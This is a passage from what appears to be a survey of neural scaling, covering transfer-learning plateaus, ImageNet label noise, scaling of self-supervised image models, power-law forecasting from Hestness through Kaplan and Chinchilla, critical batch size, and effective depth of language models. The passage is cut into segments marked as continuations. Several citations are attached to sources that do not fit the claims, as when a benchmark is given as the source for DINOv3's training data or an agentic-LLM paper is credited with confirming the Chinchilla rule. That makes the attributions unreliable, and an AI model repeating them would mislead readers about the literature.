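The leftover error on a downstream task, e_IR, changed with the upstream data. The same downstream task had different accuracy ceilings for networks trained on JFT and on ImageNet-21k. The ceiling also usually rose when the classifier had more examples per category to learn from. Ambiguous images or wrong labels in the downstream test can't explain these differences, because the error they cause would stay the same whatever the training data. Much of the apparent floor on downstream error therefore comes from how well the two tasks match and how little downstream data there is.

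Abnar and colleagues also used linear probes, fitting the few-shot classifier to each layer of the networks. For ImageNet, which resembles the upstream task, later layers always worked better. For recognising tissue types in slides of colorectal cancer, layer 5 or 6 of a 12-layer network worked better than the last. Classifying land use in satellite photographs also needed only the earlier layers. These were the tasks that had stopped benefiting from scale. Early layers detect general patterns such as edges and textures, and later ones detect finer features that suit the upstream categories, so improving the later layers does little for classifying tissue slides.

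This test could serve as an early signal of saturation, and a developer can run it on a single trained network. If a middle layer already does as well as the last one on the task of interest, more upstream training of the same kind is unlikely to help much. However, Abnar and colleagues observed the pattern in tasks they already knew to be saturated, and did not use it to predict new cases.

Controlled experiments then varied one axis at a time: the share of JFT used (2 to 100 percent), network size (9 to 324 million parameters), and the number of passes through the data (7 to 21). For each downstream task, the results fell on one curve whichever axis was increased. Scale affected downstream accuracy almost entirely through upstream accuracy, so adding data could not improve accuracy on a task that had stopped gaining from larger networks.

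Training settings could move a network off the curve. A network's last layer, the head, computes scores for the upstream categories, and developers discard it before transfer. Zhai and colleagues had found that shrinking the head's parameters more strongly during training made a network worse upstream but better in few-shot tests. Abnar and colleagues traced this to information moving from the head into the layers below, which developers keep. The best setting differed between downstream tasks, so no single trained network was best for all of them.

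Downstream performance therefore plateaus mostly because the data lacks variety. More images of the same kind do not add variety, and Abnar and colleagues proposed treating data diversity as a separate variable. Their evidence covers only supervised image recognition, and they left text to later work.

### ImageNet as a worn-out test

Some plateaus come from flaws in the test rather than limits of the network. The best network built by Kolesnikov and colleagues, BiT-L, disagreed with the official ImageNet label on 12.5 percent of the test images. When they asked people to review these disagreements, the reviewers clearly preferred the official label in only 19 percent of them, or about 2.4 percent of all the test images. In many of the other cases, the network had named another object in the photograph, or the official label was wrong.

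Relabeled images and new test sets help show whether accuracy has levelled off because the test can no longer measure improvement or because the models have reached a real limit. Beyer and colleagues corrected the labels of the existing test images to produce a version called ReaL. Other researchers built new test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from odd angles and in unexpected places. The next table compares BiT-L with ViT-G, Zhai and colleagues' largest Vision Transformer.

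| Test | BiT-L (%) | ViT-G (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, official labels | 87.5 | 90.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, cleaned labels | 90.5 | 90.8 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 58.7 | 70.5 | 11.8 |

On the cleaned labels the two networks score almost the same, and a forecaster who saw only that row would have reported that scaling had saturated. On ObjectNet, ViT-G scored far higher. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of scale, but it shows that ImageNet could no longer distinguish strong networks from stronger ones. The larger gain on the official labels may partly come from imitating the labellers' habits better, since both networks had fine-tuned on ImageNet's training images.

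Results on ImageNet-v2, a new test set from Recht and colleagues, agree with those on ObjectNet. ViT-G scored 83.3 percent on ImageNet-v2, 3 points above the previous best result and 7 points below its own score on the original test set, so there was still room to improve.

Ambiguous pictures and wrong labels do not explain the earlier plateaus on CIFAR-10. Gains from depth and width faded there at errors of 4 to 5 percent, but BiT-L later reached 0.63 percent, and about half of its remaining mistakes came from such flaws in the test. Those flaws therefore account for an error of only around 0.3 percent.

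### Image-only training at billions of parameters

Self-supervised training needs no labels, so developers can use more images. In the DINO family, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network when the two process different crops of the same image. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. *DINOv2* (2023) reported that larger networks did better whatever the training data, and described plans to keep scaling.

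The main alternative was CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption produce similar outputs. CLIP networks were better at processing images for chatbots, and many researchers credited the captions. But CLIP had also trained on far more images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, separated the two explanations by training both methods on the same 2 billion web images, at sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They connected each frozen network to the same language model and scored the language model's answers to questions about pictures on 16 benchmarks.

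The average score of the image-only networks rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of size, up to the largest. CLIP largely levelled off after 3 billion parameters, and at 5 billion and above the image-only networks could beat it. CLIP's plateau could be due to a shortage of training examples rather than a limit of CLIP itself. SigLIP 2, another image-text network, has only about 400 million parameters but had processed 45 billion examples, and it averaged 56.3, against 55.2 for the best image-only network at the same resolution. SigLIP 2 differs from CLIP in ways other than data, though.

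The image-only networks also plateaued. When Fan and colleagues raised the number of images processed from 1 to 8 billion, performance on questions about general content, factual knowledge and spatial detail stopped improving at 2 to 4 billion. Only performance on questions about charts and text in images kept improving. When they trained on ImageNet instead, growing the network from 1 to 3 billion parameters brought no gain.

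Selecting images by content improved scores on charts and text more than adding images did. Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3 percent of images that showed charts, tables or documents, and trained a 2-billion-parameter network on repeated passes through them. It scored 40.4 on charts and text, up from 26.8 when it processed the same number of images from the full set, and above CLIP's 36.1. Its score on general questions fell by 2.1 points. This fits Abnar and colleagues' argument that a downstream plateau often reflects missing variety in the upstream data.

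### Losing fine detail in long training

Longer training can also improve one ability while damaging another. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter network that its developers meant to train for a very long time. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), it was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. As training went on, the network kept improving at tasks about the whole image, such as naming its main object, but got worse at dense tasks such as outlining an object, which need an answer for each part of the image.

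The developers compared the network's outputs for different patches of one picture. Early in training, a patch's output resembled those of related patches. By 600,000 training steps, it also resembled those of many unrelated patches.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses a table of the similarity between every pair of patches, much like the tables of images in CKA. It compares the student's table with that of an earlier copy of the teacher and penalises the difference. The outputs can still change, as long as the relations between patches stay similar. According to *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026), this repaired the damaged features after about a million steps. *HERO* (2026) applied the same method to a network for cancer tissue slides, taking its reference copy from step 200,000, before the damage began. In *The Locality Trade-off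 in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a variant substantially improved the matching of corresponding parts across images in a smaller Vision Transformer, but not consistently in a larger one.

This decline is closest to a training failure, since a change to the training objective reversed it without more data or a larger network. Training loss and whole-image scores did not reveal the decline in advance, but DINOv3's developers had evidence from smaller runs, because DINOv2 had shown the same decline more weakly. In the large network, the similarity between the patch outputs and the single output that summarises the whole image also rose gradually during training. Developers can track this similarity without a labelled test, but it is not yet clear whether it rises early enough to predict the decline.

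## Power laws as forecasting tools, from 2017

The plateaus in image and recurrent networks mostly surprised the people who ran into them. From 2017, several groups tried to forecast performance by training many small networks, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to sizes they had not yet trained. This method has predicted loss well across large jumps in scale, but it has been much worse at predicting where a curve will flatten.

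### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied how error falls as training data grows. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on random subsets of each task's data, roughly doubling the subset each time. For each subset they searched for the network size that worked best, so that a shortage of parameters would not flatten the error curve. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

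Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents differed widely. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents, assuming that error has no floor.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error per doubling of data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (top-1) | 0.309 | 19% | 9× |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10× |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225× |
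| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600× |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 36,000× |

Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions. In the small data region, a network does no better than chance. This was the case for networks trained on fewer than about 25 ImageNet pictures per category. The power-law region follows, and then the irreducible error region, where the curve flattens as it nears the lowest achievable error. They reached the last region only on toy problems.

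The flattening seen on real tasks had other causes. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters after about 860 hours. Network size was the bottleneck, and small networks can be used to estimate roughly when larger ones will reach it. If the trend between those two points continues, a network with 87 million parameters would level off at around 27,000 hours, more than twice the audio available. The 87-million-parameter network stayed close to the best curve for longer than the smaller ones.

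The largest language models also drifted above the power law, word models at 10 percent of the One Billion Word text and character models at 2 percent. Hestness and colleagues suspected poor training settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap, so this was a mild training failure. In both cases the departure from the power law was a useful warning, but finding the cause took further experiments.

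"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) concluded that a better architecture lowers the whole error curve without making it steeper. If so, developers could safely choose an architecture on a small dataset. But the paper's language models were all recurrent networks, and later comparisons of less similar designs contradict the claim. Vision Transformers gained more from extra images than ResNets did, and transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did.

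### Size and data in one formula

Hestness and colleagues had to search for the best network at every scale, including the largest. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, avoided this search by fixing a rule for enlarging a network, usually by widening it. They then fitted error with the three-term formula that Hoffmann and colleagues later used for language models, adding a constant that flattens the curve at small scales, where a network's error is no worse than that of random guessing.

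They tested how well the formula extrapolates by fitting it only to small runs. On ImageNet, these runs used up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and up to an eighth of the images. The predicted errors for larger runs differed from the measured errors by an average of 4.5 percent of the measured error, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. On a collection of Wikipedia text, the average difference was 0.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percent.

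Because the formula covers both network size and dataset size, it also gives the largest network worth training on a given dataset. This is the size at which the size term has shrunk to some chosen fraction of the data term. In the invented example from the opening section, the size term starts at 0.40 and halves each time the network doubles in size, while the data term starts at 0.10 and halves each time the dataset doubles. With the original dataset, the size term falls to a tenth of the data term when the network is 40 times its original size. With twice the data, this happens at 80 times.

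Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their method only with all training settings held constant across scales, and their forecasts failed when the small runs still performed close to random guessing. Their formula also cannot predict an increase in error as networks grow, although error on their datasets eventually increased.

### Kaplan's laws and the end they predicted

Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^−0.076 when data is plentiful, with the number of training tokens D as D^−0.095 when the network is large enough, and with training compute C as C^−0.050 when compute is split in the best way. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5 percent, doubling the data by about 6 percent, and doubling the compute by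 about 3 percent. They left a floor on the loss out of their fits because they saw no sign of one, though they knew there must be one.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommends growing model size as C^0.73 and data as only C^0.27, where C is training compute. It also notes that this rule and its power laws cannot all hold. If data grows that slowly, the lowest loss the data allows falls only as about C^−0.03, but the compute law predicts C^−0.05, so the predicted loss would eventually be lower than the data allows.

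Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling laws for compute and data would contradict each other at around 8.6 × 10^23 operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The laws had to fail at or before that point, and the researchers conjectured that it might also be where transformers had extracted all the reliable information in text.

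### Chinchilla and the misread axis

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found a very different rule, under which size and data should grow equally.

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of model size | C^0.73 | C^0.50 |
| Growth of data | C^0.27 | C^0.50 |
| With 10× compute | 5.5× size, 1.8× data | 3.2× size, 3.2× data |
| With 1,000× compute | 155× size, 6.5× data | 32× size, 32× data |

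They reached this rule in three ways. First, they trained each of several network sizes for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size within each, and plotted loss against size. The lowest point on each curve gave the best size for that budget. Third, they fitted the loss formula. The best size grew as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively.

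The experiments with fixed budgets went up to 3 × 10^21 operations. DeepMind had trained its largest model, Gopher, with about 190 times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and tested this by training one, Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
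| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU, exam questions (%) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension (%) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks (%) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word (%) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (%) | 79.2 | 80.8 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues chose its size before training it, so the result tested a genuine forecast. But it was a single comparison, and Chinchilla also used a somewhat different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Chinchilla may also have seen more of the test material, because it was trained on four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to tests where leakage was likely.

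Before Chinchilla, developers had been enlarging models while keeping the amount of training data nearly fixed. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and MT-NLG, with 175 to 530 billion parameters, had all trained on about 270 to 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored only about one point higher on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The gains from size had saturated only for that amount of data, so this was a bottleneck, but someone who looked only at those scores could have mistaken it for a general limit on size.

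Kaplan and colleagues' error about data had several causes. One was the mismatched training schedule described in the opening section. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the difference between the two results to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, together with the small size of their models. They left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. In a network of 8 layers and width 512, that table holds 25.7 million parameters, about as many as the 25.2 million they counted. In a network of 32 layers and width 4,096, it adds only 3 percent. The omission therefore distorted their measure of size most in the small networks from which they extrapolated.

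Chinchilla also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues found. If data grows as C^0.50, the lowest loss the data allows falls as about C^−0.048, nearly as fast as the compute law requires. The predicted end of scaling came from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for splitting compute between model size and data, not from the information in text. Chinchilla used more than a trillion tokens and two-thirds of the compute at which they expected their laws to fail. Meta later trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

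The equal-growth rule has held up better than the formula behind it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. The published uncertainty range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Refitting the formula gave results that agreed with the other two methods. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule also holds under sizable changes in the assumptions. It applies only when the aim is to minimize loss for a fixed training budget, and many developers now train small models on far more data than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

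### Why floors are hard to forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains three networks, each twice the size of the last, and their losses are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.65. If the loss is a power law plus a floor, each doubling reduces it by a constant fraction of the previous reduction. Here the reductions are 0.20 and 0.15, so that fraction is three-quarters. With endless doubling, the reductions would add up to 0.20 / (1 − 0.75) = 0.80, so the loss would fall from 1.00 towards a floor of 0.20.

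| Third loss | Ratio of gains | Sum of all gains | Implied floor | Forecast after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.33 | None (−0.33) | Impossible (−0.07) |

A difference of 0.01 in one measurement determines whether the developer forecasts a floor, no floor, or a loss below zero. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the random starting point of training alone shifts the loss by about 0.02. The forecast for the next doubling varies much less, at 0.54, 0.51 or 0.49. A fitted curve can therefore help in planning the next run even when it is useless for finding the floor.

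Training more networks helps, because the curve with a floor of 0.20 and the curve with no floor move apart. By the fifth network they differ by 0.04, which is more than the usual noise. The floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is still quite uncertain. They published a value of 1.69, and the replication attempt, using much the same data, estimated about 1.8.

A floor can also make the fitted exponent smaller. If the loss is a floor plus a power law, a straight line drawn through a short stretch of the curve on logarithmic axes has a slope equal to the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. With the published floor of 1.69 and size exponent of 0.34, a model whose loss is 2.2 has a reducible share of 23 percent, so the slope is about 0.08. That is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found without a floor. The two studies used different text and tokens, so the match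 may be partly luck, but it shows that both formulas can describe the same measurements. Their forecasts differ, because with the floor the slope drops to 0.04 by the time the loss reaches 1.9, while without it the slope stays the same.

### Predicting the largest useful batch

The clearest example of an early signal that worked involves batch size, the number of examples whose gradients are averaged before each update. Developers can use more compute in the same time by splitting a larger batch across more chips. Beyond some size, a larger batch barely improves the update, so the extra chips are wasted.

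McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, predicted that size from the noise in the gradient. Each example gives a slightly different gradient, and a larger batch averages out the differences. Their measure, the gradient noise scale, is

B_noise ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the average gradient over all the data, and |G|² is its squared length. tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across individual examples, summed over all parameters. For example, if a model has two parameters, an average gradient of (3, 4), and variances of 1,000 and 1,500, then |G|² is 25, tr(Σ) is 2,500, and the noise scale is 2,500 / 25 = 100. In a batch of 100 examples, the noise is as large as the signal.

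Under some simplifying assumptions, one update makes the maximum possible progress divided by (1 + B_noise/B), where B is the batch size. In this example, a batch of 100 achieves half of the maximum, a batch of 200 achieves two-thirds, and a batch of 1,000 achieves about 91 percent. McCandlish and colleagues call the batch size equal to B_noise the critical batch size. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

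The noise scale takes almost no extra compute to measure. In a run spread over many chips, each chip already computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and comparing the size of those gradients with the size of their average gives the noise scale. A single small-batch run is enough, even if only partly complete, provided its learning rate is well tuned.

To check the predictions, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and measured where the gains faded. The table gives averages over training for some of their tasks.

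| Task | Predicted (noise scale) | Measured critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing and rebuilding images of house numbers | 2 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 900 | 200 |
| Recognising house numbers | 4,000 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 900 |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| One Billion Word text, in tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| One-on-one matches in the video game Dota, in frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

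Most of the predictions are within a factor of ten of the measured values, and the worst in the table is off by a factor of 20. That is imprecise, but the measured values range from 40 to 3 million, and developers previously had little to guide them except trial and error. The noise scale also grew during training, as the measured limit did, because the average gradient shrinks as the loss falls. LSTMs of different sizes had about the same noise scale at any given loss.

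The method has done worse on recent language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested it on open OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They measured the critical batch size directly by continuing to train a partly trained model with several batch sizes, for 2 billion tokens each, and finding the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the others. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the measured critical batch size, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

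They point to two assumptions behind the formula. It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. It also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. Merrill and colleagues chose their tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily, and a longer test might have given larger estimates, but neither is likely to explain a gap of that size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate.

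Measuring the critical batch size directly gives a better signal. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both model sizes. A developer could therefore measure it on a small model and use the result for a large one. Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch and doubled it as the critical batch size rose. This let them train the 1-billion-parameter model with 43 percent fewer updates and a slightly lower loss.

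### What theory can say about where a curve bends

Theory could help forecasters by predicting the point at which one axis takes over from another as the limit. Maloney and colleagues start from a formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to size and data together:

L = [(Nc/N)^0.74 + Dc/D]^0.103

Nc and Dc are fitted constants. The main limit changes from model size to data where the two terms in the brackets are equal. With these constants and 22 billion tokens, that happens at about 7 billion parameters. The loss there is 7 percent higher than with unlimited data, and at 1 billion parameters it is already 2 percent higher. If the formula is right, the loss shows signs of a bottleneck well in advance.

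Maloney and colleagues also explain why power laws arise, using a simplified model they can solve exactly. In this model, data varies along many independent directions, and the variation weakens as a power law from one direction to the next. Each additional example lets the network learn about one more direction, and the network needs one more parameter to store what it learns. It is therefore best to increase network size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found by experiment.

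The number of directions in this model is finite, and once the network or the dataset exceeds it, the loss stops following the power law. Rosenfeld had pointed out in 2021 that theory explained the power laws but not the plateau, and this limit is a possible mechanism for a plateau. It doesn't yet yield a forecast, because nobody knows how many directions natural text has. The model is also much simpler than a language model, since it only fits weights on top of fixed random features and doesn't learn its own.

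In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri and colleagues distinguish two regimes, which apply to both the amount of data and the width of the network. In resolution-limited scaling, where data or width is scarce, the loss falls with an exponent that depends on the structure of the data. In variance-limited scaling, where it is already plentiful, the loss approaches a plateau, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to one over the amount of data or the width, an exponent of 1 whatever the dataset.

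Forecasters can compare the gains from successive doublings. If each doubling gains about half as much as the one before, the exponent is close to 1 and the developer is probably scaling along the wrong axis. In language models with a true exponent of around 0.3, each gain should be about 80 percent of the last. Noise limits this test as well as the estimate of the floor, because both depend on the ratio of successive gains.

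Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe curves whose slope changes by joining several power laws smoothly. With one break, their formula is

L = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, d is the position of the break, and f sets how gradual the change in exponent is. Far below d the exponent is c0, and far above it the exponent is c0 + c1, so a negative c1 means gains slow down.

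The formula can describe almost any learning curve, but it can predict a break only if the break is gradual. The parameter f sets how gradual it is, with smaller values giving a sharper break. If c1 = −0.2 and f = 1, the loss at a tenth of the distance to the break is already 2 percent above the old power law, which careful measurements could detect. If f = 0.1, the loss even halfway to the break is only 0.002 percent above it, which is too little for any experiment to detect. A forecaster who has seen only a straight line therefore cannot rule out a sharp bend just beyond the last run.

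### How far forecasts have reached

Despite these difficulties, forecasts of loss have been accurate even at far more compute than was used to fit them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a power law fitted to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales, so the forecast's accuracy depended on keeping those methods stable.

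Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, made similar forecasts with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of two large runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. One run trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a compute-optimal amount of data, and the other trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 32 times the compute-optimal amount.

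Forecasts of benchmark scores have covered smaller increases in compute than forecasts of loss. Gadre and colleagues predicted loss from experiments with a three-hundredth of the compute, but needed a twentieth to predict the average error over a set of benchmarks. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth.

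Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explain part of the difference in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option 20 percent and every wrong option less, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 30 percent but one wrong option 35 percent, so it answers incorrectly even though its loss on the right answer has improved from 1.61 to 1.20. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how probability moves among the wrong options, which changes much less regularly with scale than the loss does.

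A flat benchmark score can also come just before a jump. Suppose that half of a benchmark's questions are easy and already solved, and the other half each need ten correct steps in a row. Six models of increasing scale get any one step right 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent of the time. Their benchmark scores are 50, 50, 51, 55, 67 and 80 percent. Anyone who stopped after the third model would have reported a plateau, although accuracy on each step had been improving all along.

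New training methods can also make a forecast too low. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in March 2022, 7.6 points more than Gopher, with no more compute. A curve of scores against compute could not have predicted this gain, because it came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and training data.

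*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to forecast benchmark accuracy from the scores of existing models. This allows for curves of many shapes, but the network can still learn only from the kinds that earlier models produced. In OpenAI's tests of Hindsight Neglect, a task where a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models did worse than smaller ones up to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

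## Depth and width in language models, 2019 to 2026

The formulas that Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues fitted to language models depend on the total number of parameters but not on how they are divided between depth and width. A developer building a billion-parameter model still has to choose between a few wide layers and many narrow ones. Transformers have residual connections in every layer, so the training failure that limited plain image networks to 19 layers should not return in the same form. Even so, extra layers have often improved models less than researchers hoped, and several groups now report that many layers of large models do little.

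A transformer layer, or block, consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. The model's width is the number of entries in that sum for each token.

### Translation networks stuck at six blocks

The standard translation transformer had six encoder blocks and six decoder blocks. In *Depth Growing for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to go deeper, using 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones.

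| Blocks in each half | BLEU, German | BLEU, French |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28.91 | 42.69 |
| 8 | 28.75 | 42.63 |
| 10 | 28.63 | 42.73 |
| 8, grown from 6 | 29.92 | 43.27 |

Stacking more blocks lowered the German score and left the French one almost unchanged. The last row shows their remedy, which was to train a six-block network, freeze it, and train two more blocks on top that read both the original word vectors and the frozen blocks' output. With four added blocks, the German score rose to 30.07. Adding two blocks without the new connections did not help, even on top of a trained six-block network.

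The plateau was probably a training failure, since the same training sentences were enough to get past it. The evidence is weaker than for residual networks because Wu and colleagues report BLEU scores but no training errors. Their deeper system also used the six-block and eight-block networks together to rank candidate translations. Ordinary ensembling of two separately trained networks gained more than 0.8 BLEU points, so much of the improvement may have come from combining the networks.

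### A depth limit set by width

*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) predicted that a transformer can use extra layers only if it is wide enough. The paper analysed a simplified transformer, without activation functions or normalisation, in which each attention layer multiplies three transformed copies of its input. The complexity of what such a network can compute therefore grows very quickly with depth.

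They measured that complexity by separation rank, which is defined for a passage whose tokens are split into two halves. It is the smallest number of products that must be added together to give the network's output, where each product is a function of one half times a function of the other. For example, if each half is a single number, a or b, then the output (a + b)² needs three products: a² × 1, 2a × b and 1 × b². A network with a separation rank of 1 cannot take account of how the halves fit together.

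In the simplified network, the logarithm of the rank roughly triples with each added layer while the number of layers is below the base-3 logarithm of the width. Past that threshold, the logarithm of the rank grows only in proportion to width times depth, so adding layers helps no more than adding width. For a width of 768, the threshold is about six layers.

To test this on ordinary transformers, Levine and colleagues trained language models with 6 to 48 layers and between one million and 600 million parameters. They compared deeper and shallower networks of the same size. At small sizes the deeper network had no advantage, and at larger sizes it was clearly better. The width at which a network should become deeper followed a simple rule:

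ln(width) = 5.04 + 0.0555 × layers

Each doubling of width justifies about 12 more layers, compared with less than one in the simplified network. The experiments confirmed that the best depth grows with the logarithm of width, but the theory could not supply the constant of proportionality. It also failed to predict that deep networks do worse than shallow ones at small sizes.

The rule gives about 34 layers for the width of 1,024 that Wu and colleagues used. Their networks were encoder–decoder translation models rather than language models, but 34 is far enough above six that width is unlikely to explain a plateau at six blocks.

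Levine and colleagues then extrapolated to larger models, projecting that GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers of width 12,288, would be better with 80 layers of width 13,500. For a trillion parameters, they projected 95 layers of width 30,100. The largest crossover they had measured was at roughly half a billion parameters, so the GPT-3 forecast extends the rule to a model about 300 times larger. They stated an uncertainty of 20 percent in the crossover size at 100 layers, assuming that the logarithmic form still holds there.

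### How researchers measure effective depth

From 2024, researchers turned to studying what the layers of trained models do. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly half the layers were less effective than expected in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It attributed this to pre-layer normalisation (Pre-LN), which rescales the input to each part of a layer. Pre-LN makes training stable, but it lets the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, keep growing. If each layer added an independent vector of length 1, the sum would have length about 2 after four layers and about 8 after 64, so the fifth layer's addition would be about half as long as the existing sum and the 65th layer's about an eighth as long.

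An earlier comparison shows that normalisation does affect which layers matter. *Mix-LN* (2024) examined two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. With Pre-LN, deleting a single layer after the first usually made almost no difference. With the older Post-LN, which normalises after each addition, the first eight layers were dispensable and layers 9 to 11 were critical. Post-LN's drawback was that its early layers received very small gradients.

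Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked in detail at Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics questions. They used several measurements:

- The size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream. It dropped sharply about halfway through the network and recovered only in the last few layers.
- The direction of each addition relative to the stream. In much of the first half, layers tended to cancel what was already there. In the second half they tended to reinforce it.
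- The effect of skipping a layer. Skipping one in the second half barely changed the model's computations for later tokens, though it did change the prediction for the current one.
- The "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to find what it would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one at around the same halfway point.

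The 2025 paper "Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?" concluded that the second half of a model's layers mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. Harder questions did not make the model use later layers more. The paper also tested what a deeper model does with its extra layers by fitting linear maps from the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those of the 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the larger model seemed to spread similar steps over more layers.

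Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used these measurements to calculate effective depth in three ways. The first takes the layer where additions switch from cancelling the stream to reinforcing it. The second takes the layer where the logit lens prediction has come halfway to the final one, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third takes the layer where the lens's top five tokens overlap the model's final five by more than 30 percent. The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for the Qwen 2.5 instruction-tuned models on school mathematics.

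| Parameters | Layers | Switch to reinforcing | Halfway to final prediction | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

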